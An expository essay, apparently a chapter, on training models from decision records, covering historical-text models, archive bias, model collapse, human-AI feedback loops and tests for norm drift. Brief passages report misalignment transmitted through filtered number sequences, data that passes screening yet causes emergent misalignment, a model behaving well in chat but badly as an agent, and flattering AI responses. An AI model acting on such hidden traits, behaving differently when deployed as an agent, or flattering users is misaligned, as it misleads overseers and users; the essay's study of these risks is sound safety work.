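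For recovering past norms, it matters more whether Talkie's verdicts match what people thought at the time. Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight of the topics and found agreement on five. Coin tosses would match the polls on at least five topics about 36 percent of the time. Gallup polling began only in the mid-1930s, and some of the polls used date from the 1960s, so a mismatch may reflect a real change in opinion. The test therefore gives little evidence either way about how well Talkie represents the public of 1930.

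Another benchmark, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can write as people of a particular time and background would have. It has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Given a choice of answers, Talkie assigned the highest probability to the authentic one more often than modern open models did. But when it had to write passages itself, it scored 33 out of 100, compared with 72 for GPT-5.6. Its prose also sounded about 13 years too recent on average. GPT-5.6's prose was much closer to the right date, even though its training data includes later writing.

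A cut-off therefore limits what a model knows but doesn't keep the earlier years separate. A model trained on three decades of a committee's records would probably mix periods too, and could blend the strictness of one chair with the leniency of the next. Details about who is speaking, and when, seem to help. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the author and period, its score for writing passages fell from 68 to 54. Curators should therefore keep the date and decision-maker with each ruling, and developers should include both in the training text.

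### Whose writing survives

Talkie could also disagree with the polls because the people who answered them were not the people who wrote its training text. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from a workshop they organized that these models inherit the biases of archives, which depend on what survived, what was later digitized and which languages dominated. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. They added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo to their test, which makes the test more varied but doesn't change what the models learned.

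Training text can be lopsided. Books from Harvard's libraries make up 97.7 percent of the collection behind Luo and colleagues' 1913 model, while the Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve some spoken language, make up 0.07 percent. A model trained on this collection may be a fair guide to the norms of people whose books Harvard acquired, but it has much less evidence of what their servants thought. The fee file that omits half its waivers has a similar gap, but nobody can count the entries missing from this collection.

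A model trained on old texts may show their prejudices only when a prompt raises the subject. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. A small model continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and a larger one continued it with invented population figures in the style of a demographic report. The larger model continued a neutral opening for a news item with a birth notice. A developer who tests only with neutral prompts could therefore miss the prejudice, though these are single samples and don't show how often either kind of text appears.

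*Wieszcz-XIX* argues against suppressing such output, because historians need to see what the period's writing contained. An office that decides people's applications would need to avoid it, either by correcting the model or by choosing another one.

### Screening entries and testing the model

Curators usually check a record one entry at a time. This catches wrong labels and cruel rulings, but a model learns from all the entries together. Deleting ten waivers from the fee file left only genuine rulings, but together those rulings implied that hardship counts against a late payer. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass item-by-item safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

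Training examples can sometimes make a model misaligned even when a reader would find nothing wrong with them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1, made misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A committee's own rulings seem less likely to carry such signals, but the risk matters once an AI system drafts some of them.

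Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the data. Solaiman and Dennison's design is a good start because it compares the trained model with the original and a control. The fee office could test all three on requests held back from training and check the results separately for small groups, such as late payers in hardship. It should then test them on related matters such as rent and fines, and then on questions unrelated to money. If the system will send letters or change accounts, some tests should let it do so in a simulated office, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat but badly as an agent.

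Such tests need to be fairly large. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a test of 50 answers will miss the problem about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a test of 300. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

Screening is still worth doing because removing a bad ruling takes less work than discovering its effects later. Leaving out rulings can also help explain a bad test result. If the trained model is harsh towards people who complain, the office can train new copies, each without one clerk's rulings, and see which copy is no longer harsh.

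## How learned norms drift as the record is extended

A model that passes its tests may fail them later if the office keeps adding decisions to the record and retraining the model on it. The record can change because the committee revises its norms, because different requests arrive, or because the model's own decisions are added and used to train the next version.

Only some of this drift is error. If the committee has become more lenient after reflection, the model should become more lenient too. A change in the mix of requests isn't necessarily a problem either. Suppose next year's 100 requests include 60 from people in hardship who have never paid late, up from 40, and only 10 from each of the two groups without hardship. If the committee kept granting each group's requests at the same rate as before, it would grant 70 requests instead of 58.

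*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a change in the mix of cases *covariate shift* and a change in how the facts relate to the outcome *concept shift*. Either can come from outside the model or from the model itself. If the model refuses someone in hardship, that person may fall behind on the next bill too and have a late payment on file when they next apply. Applicants who learn that hardship counts may also start to mention it more often.

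New kinds of requests are harder to handle. If a payment app fails for a day, the original record has no decisions about people who paid late because of it, and the model's guess about the first such request may become the only example for the rest. If precedents are binding, the order in which these requests arrive can also change the norm.

### Feeding the model's decisions back into the file

The effect of the model's own decisions is the easiest to calculate. The committee split its decisions 10 to 10 on the 20 requests that combined hardship with earlier lateness. Suppose the model decides all such requests from now on.

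| How the model decides | What the office does with the decisions | Grant rate in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the likelier decision and grants ties | Adds 20 each round | 50%, 75%, 83%, and on towards 100% |
| Grants at random, at the rate in the file | Adds each one before the next request | Settles at an unpredictable level, on average 50% |
| Grants at random, at the rate in the file | Replaces the file with 20 new decisions each round | Ends at 0% or 100% |

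In the first row, the file has 10 grants out of 20, then 30 out of 40, then 50 out of 60. The model breaks a tie only in the first round, because grants are in the majority afterwards. If it had refused ties, the grant rate would have fallen to 25 and then 17 percent. A programmer's choice between "at least 50 percent" and "more than 50 percent" would look like a settled norm of the committee. If the committee itself had decided to grant all such requests from now on, the file would show the same 50, 75 and 83 percent.

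The second row is a *Pólya urn*, named after a process in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. Early luck matters a great deal, because each of the first few decisions shifts the odds of all the later ones. The long-run rate follows a Beta(10, 10) distribution, with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 1/(2√21), or about 11 percentage points. It has a 37 percent chance of ending up below 40 or above 60 percent. Starting with 200 evenly split rulings instead of 20 would cut the standard deviation to 3.5 points.

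In the third row, a useful measure of variety is p(1 − p), where *p* is the grant rate. It is greatest at 50 percent and zero when every decision is the same. With 20 new decisions each round, its expected value shrinks by one twentieth:

E[p<sub>new</sub>(1 − p<sub>new</sub>)] = (1 − 1/20) × p(1 − p).

After 14 rounds it has about halved, since 0.95<sup>14</sup> is 0.49. The office eventually grants every such request or refuses every one, with equal probability. Across a hundred such offices, the average grant rate would probably stay near 50 percent, so somebody who looked only at the average would not notice the drift.

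Rare exceptions disappear first. The committee granted 2 of the 20 requests from late payers who were not in hardship. If the office replaces those rulings with 20 decisions sampled at the same rate, there is a 12 percent chance that the new file contains no waivers. In that case, the model would never grant one again.

### Model collapse

Researchers call this kind of loss *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the models lose information about rare events. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper proves that if each generation learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, even models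 that fit their data perfectly eventually produce only one value. The chance of ending at a given value equals its share of the original data, so the third office is as likely to finish with all grants as with all refusals.

They also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Performance on the original text got worse. The decline was slight when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, though those models also trained for twice as long. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By analogy, after several generations a fee model might make fewer exceptions but also a few bizarre rulings.

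Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories for several generations. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. The larger dataset only partly explains this difference, since models trained on an equally large set of generated stories, without the originals, still got worse, though more slowly. Another language model had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset rather than of human writing in particular.

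They also prove, for a simple linear model, that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data are replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. The same thing happens in the fee file. If the office keeps the original 20 rulings and adds 20 sampled decisions each round, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the file, so expected variety falls by only about 3 percent in total, however many rounds follow.

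Keeping the old data doesn't always preserve detail, however. In an experiment with pictures of faces, models that kept the old data still had slowly rising error and stopped generating details such as glasses. Keeping the data also doesn't stop a consistent bias from shifting the norm. The office that grants tied cases never deletes anything, and its grant rate still rises toward 100 percent.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions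 depend mostly on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their conclusion isn't independent.

Newer work has not settled how much machine-made data is safe. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites findings that range from serious harm from a small share of such data to no collapse at all. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and another result that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. An office would bias its selection toward waivers if it stored only the decisions that nobody appealed, because people seldom appeal against a waiver.

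*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data does worse than one trained on real data alone, even when its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define collapse, counting a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. This definition is the most useful one for the fee office, because the alternative to storing the model's decisions is to have people decide those requests. The office does have one advantage over most of these experiments, which is that real applicants keep supplying the facts, so only the decision labels can collapse.

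### People who learn from the model

Storing only human decisions would break the loop if the model did not influence people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI influences people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people judged 53 percent to be more sad. A neural network trained on their judgments classified 65 percent as more sad.

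New participants then judged 300 arrays, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. They had called 49.9 percent of arrays sad before this, and called 61.4 percent sad in the last block of trials. The second figure counts only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had absorbed its bias and weren't just deferring to it. The bias didn't grow when people took the network's place in the chain.

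The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3 percent switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean towards "sad", it classified every array as sad. Similarly, a fee model that always picks the likelier decision will grant every request from a group whose requests the committee grants 53 percent of the time.

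Beliefs about the source also mattered. People changed their answer a third of the time when an AI disagreed with them, but only 11 percent of the time when another person did. When the experimenters presented human answers as an AI's, people changed their own answers 32 percent of the time.

A committee that debates a letter for ten minutes may be harder to sway than someone who sees faces for half a second. The experiment also tested only one round of the feedback loop, because the researchers didn't train a new network on responses from the people the first had influenced. The influence can also be good. In another task, people estimated how many dots in a moving pattern were going right, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm increased their bias by an equivalent amount, but they thought it had influenced them less than the accurate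 one had.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI responses can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that such loops could entrench false or harmful beliefs across a whole population. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from an AI's advice. The AI forms its advice from what the people believe, but each person treats it as independent evidence and so counts their own view twice. If *N* is the number of participants including the AI, λ<sub>1</sub> is how much the AI trusts each person and λ<sub>2</sub> is how much each person trusts the AI, the group is certain to miss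 the truth when

(N − 1) λ<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

Above this threshold, the double-counted confidence grows exponentially while new observations accumulate only steadily, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Five committee members and an AI would cross it if each side gave the other's view 45 percent of its stated weight. But this result depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting, and people who realized that the AI was repeating their own opinions could discount its view. It also depends on the question having a true answer, and a question about leniency may not have one.

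Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, about questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority only summarized the group's own beliefs. Opinions became less varied on all four topics, and the groups moved close to one end of the range of opinion. This shows that lock-in can happen when simulated people are told how far to trust an authority and get no new evidence, but it is weak evidence about real people.

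To study real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations in WildChat. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts in people's messages also doesn't show that their values have become more alike, since they may just have found fewer uses for the chatbot.

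### Deciders who really change their minds

Most methods for learning from decisions assume that the deciders' norms stay fixed. If a committee refused every borderline waiver request for five years and then granted every one for the next five, behaviour cloning on the full record would give such a request a 50 percent chance of approval, which matches neither period.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) instead estimates how the deciders' priorities change from one decision to the next, and applies its method to US records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. For each available organ, somebody chose one patient from the waiting list. The method scores each patient by a weighted sum of eight facts, including age, weight difference from the donor, and whether the patient was on dialysis or life support. Patients with higher scores are more likely to get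 the organ, by the same exponential formula as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One version lets the weights take a small random step between decisions, so nearby decisions help estimate each other's weights, but the weights of 2020 can be very different from those of 1995.

A hospital authority could use the weights to check whether a new guideline had changed practice. If the guideline told doctors to consider two facts and the weight of only one increased, it had only partly worked. It is harder to tell why a weight changed. Hüyük and colleagues interpret changes as doctors learning which facts matter for a good result, but doctors could also have started to care more about a particular group of patients, and their choices would look the same. If doctors had started using a predictive model partway through the record, the weights would reflect its influence too.

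In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to learn how human morals improve, so that the systems don't entrench the mistakes of their own time. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on text from each of nine centuries, between 1221 and 2022, and used the models as stand-ins for people of each period. An AI agent then had to follow the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral development.

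The simplest approach retrains the agent on each century's preferences. Another extends recent trends and trains the agent on the forecast. For example, if a committee granted 40 percent of borderline requests one year and 50 percent the next, the second approach might train the agent to grant 60 percent. The table compares the first approach with a version of the second that forecasts two centuries ahead. Both use DPO, and higher scores are better within each row.

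| Task | Retraining each century | Forecasting two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict later values | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Interact without holding people back | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did slightly worse even at prediction. When reinforcement learning replaced DPO, however, the best results with forecasting beat the best results without it on the first two tasks. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and concede that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The texts are almost entirely in English.

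The scoring treats values from later centuries as better, which is a bigger problem for an office. People can argue for that in the case of slavery, but norms also change for the worse, as the spread of eugenics before *Buck v. Bell* shows. A committee that has been growing more lenient for two years may also have gone as far as it wants to. Retraining on the committee's actual decisions is slower but doesn't commit it to a norm it hasn't adopted.

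### A test for telling revision from drift

The office can prepare a test before it starts using the model. It keeps about 100 old requests out of training, including many borderline ones, and has the committee decide them again. A year later, it gives the same requests to the model, the current members, and people who know the work but haven't used the model, such as retired members. Nobody sees the model's answers or the earlier decisions.

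| Model's answers | Members' answers | Answers from people who haven't used the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The model has drifted |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | People have revised their norms and the model has followed |
| Same | Changed | Changed | People have revised their norms and the model is out of date |
| Changed | Changed | Same | The model may have influenced the members |

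If no answers have changed but the office's overall grant rate has, the mix of requests is probably different.

Some answers will change for no reason, as they did in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose the members change 20 of their 100 answers. If they are only being inconsistent, about as many answers should change from refusal to grant as from grant to refusal. A split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

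For the case in the last row of the table, the office would need to talk to the members, because they may have learned something that retired colleagues don't know. They may have adopted a new policy, in which case they can say when and why. Or the model may have pointed out a consideration that they now accept. The office could show them their old and new answers side by side, explain how the model might have influenced them, and ask which they stand by. If they choose the new answers for reasons they can defend, the change counts as a revision, even if the idea came from the model. This relies on their judgment, which the model may have affected, but any test relies on somebody's judgment about what the norm should be.

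### What the safeguards achieve and cost

Keeping the original rulings is the easiest safeguard and has the best experimental support, but it mainly prevents random loss of variety. To limit a steady push in one direction, the office would also have to give the original rulings a fixed weight in training. If the 20 split rulings always counted for half, the grant rate at the office that grants ties would stay at 75 percent. But it would also stay at 75 percent if the committee had really decided to grant every such request. Because a fixed weight holds back revision as much as drift, somebody has to be able to change the weight when the committee changes its mind.

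Admitting only human decisions to the record prevents the model from learning directly from its own decisions, but it takes staff time because people have to keep deciding requests that the model could handle. If they decide only appeals against refusals, the new entries won't cover waivers that the model granted but should have refused. The office could avoid this by sending a random tenth of all requests to the committee without the model's recommendation. A member who has spent months reading the model's recommendations may still have picked up its biases, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, so withholding the recommendation reduces the model's influence through people but doesn't remove it.

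If the office marks who made each entry, it can change its policy later. Marking is easy when the entry is made and very hard afterwards. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect machine-made text in unmarked collections, notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for detecting it. A one-word decision label contains nothing for a detector to examine. The mark also has to be more detailed than "human" or "AI". In the AAA's arbitration service, for example, a person revises and signs an AI system's draft, so a useful entry would keep the draft, the changes and the signer's name.

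A mark helps only if the model uses it. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) gave two small language models reports about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a server was secure. Every prompt showed which reports contained a new observation and which only repeated an earlier one. After ordinary training on the task, repetitions still changed the models' confidence. Eight repetitions moved their log-odds by 1.0 and 1.1 on average, enough to turn a 50 percent probability into about 73 or 75 percent. The researchers then trained the models to keep their answer the same when a report added nothing new and to update consistently when one did. This reduced the drift by 91 and 89 percent, and the models still responded to new evidence.

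If one panel makes a ruling and two others merely follow it, a model trained in this way might count the three rulings as one piece of evidence instead of three. But in these experiments the information about sources was always correct, the questions were artificial, and a formula simulated the people who repeated the model's answers. The marks an office uses to record sources will contain mistakes, and a member may not know whether an opinion came from the applicant's letter or from last month's drafts.

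Overruling and deleting fix errors that someone has already found. Correcting a stored ruling early matters because wrong labels can spread to later decisions. The work mainly takes staff time, since a change of policy can mean relabelling thousands of entries, as it did at Xiaohongshu. Deletion is safest when the office chooses entries by their source, such as everything that a faulty version of the model decided in March. Choosing them by outcome can teach the model a norm that nobody holds, as deleting the ten waivers did. Keeping an overruled entry in the file lets people trace later decisions that relied on it, but the developer has to make sure that training doesn't count it as still in force.

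Comparing the model with fresh human judgments is the only one of these safeguards that can reveal drift nobody suspected. If three members each spend five minutes on each of 100 requests, the test takes 25 hours in total. A sample of 100 requests is enough to estimate a grant rate to within about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many. So a yearly test would catch the jump from 50 to 75 percent but could easily miss a shift of five points. People who haven't used the model will become harder to find each year, so their judgments and reasons are worth collecting before the model decides its first request.
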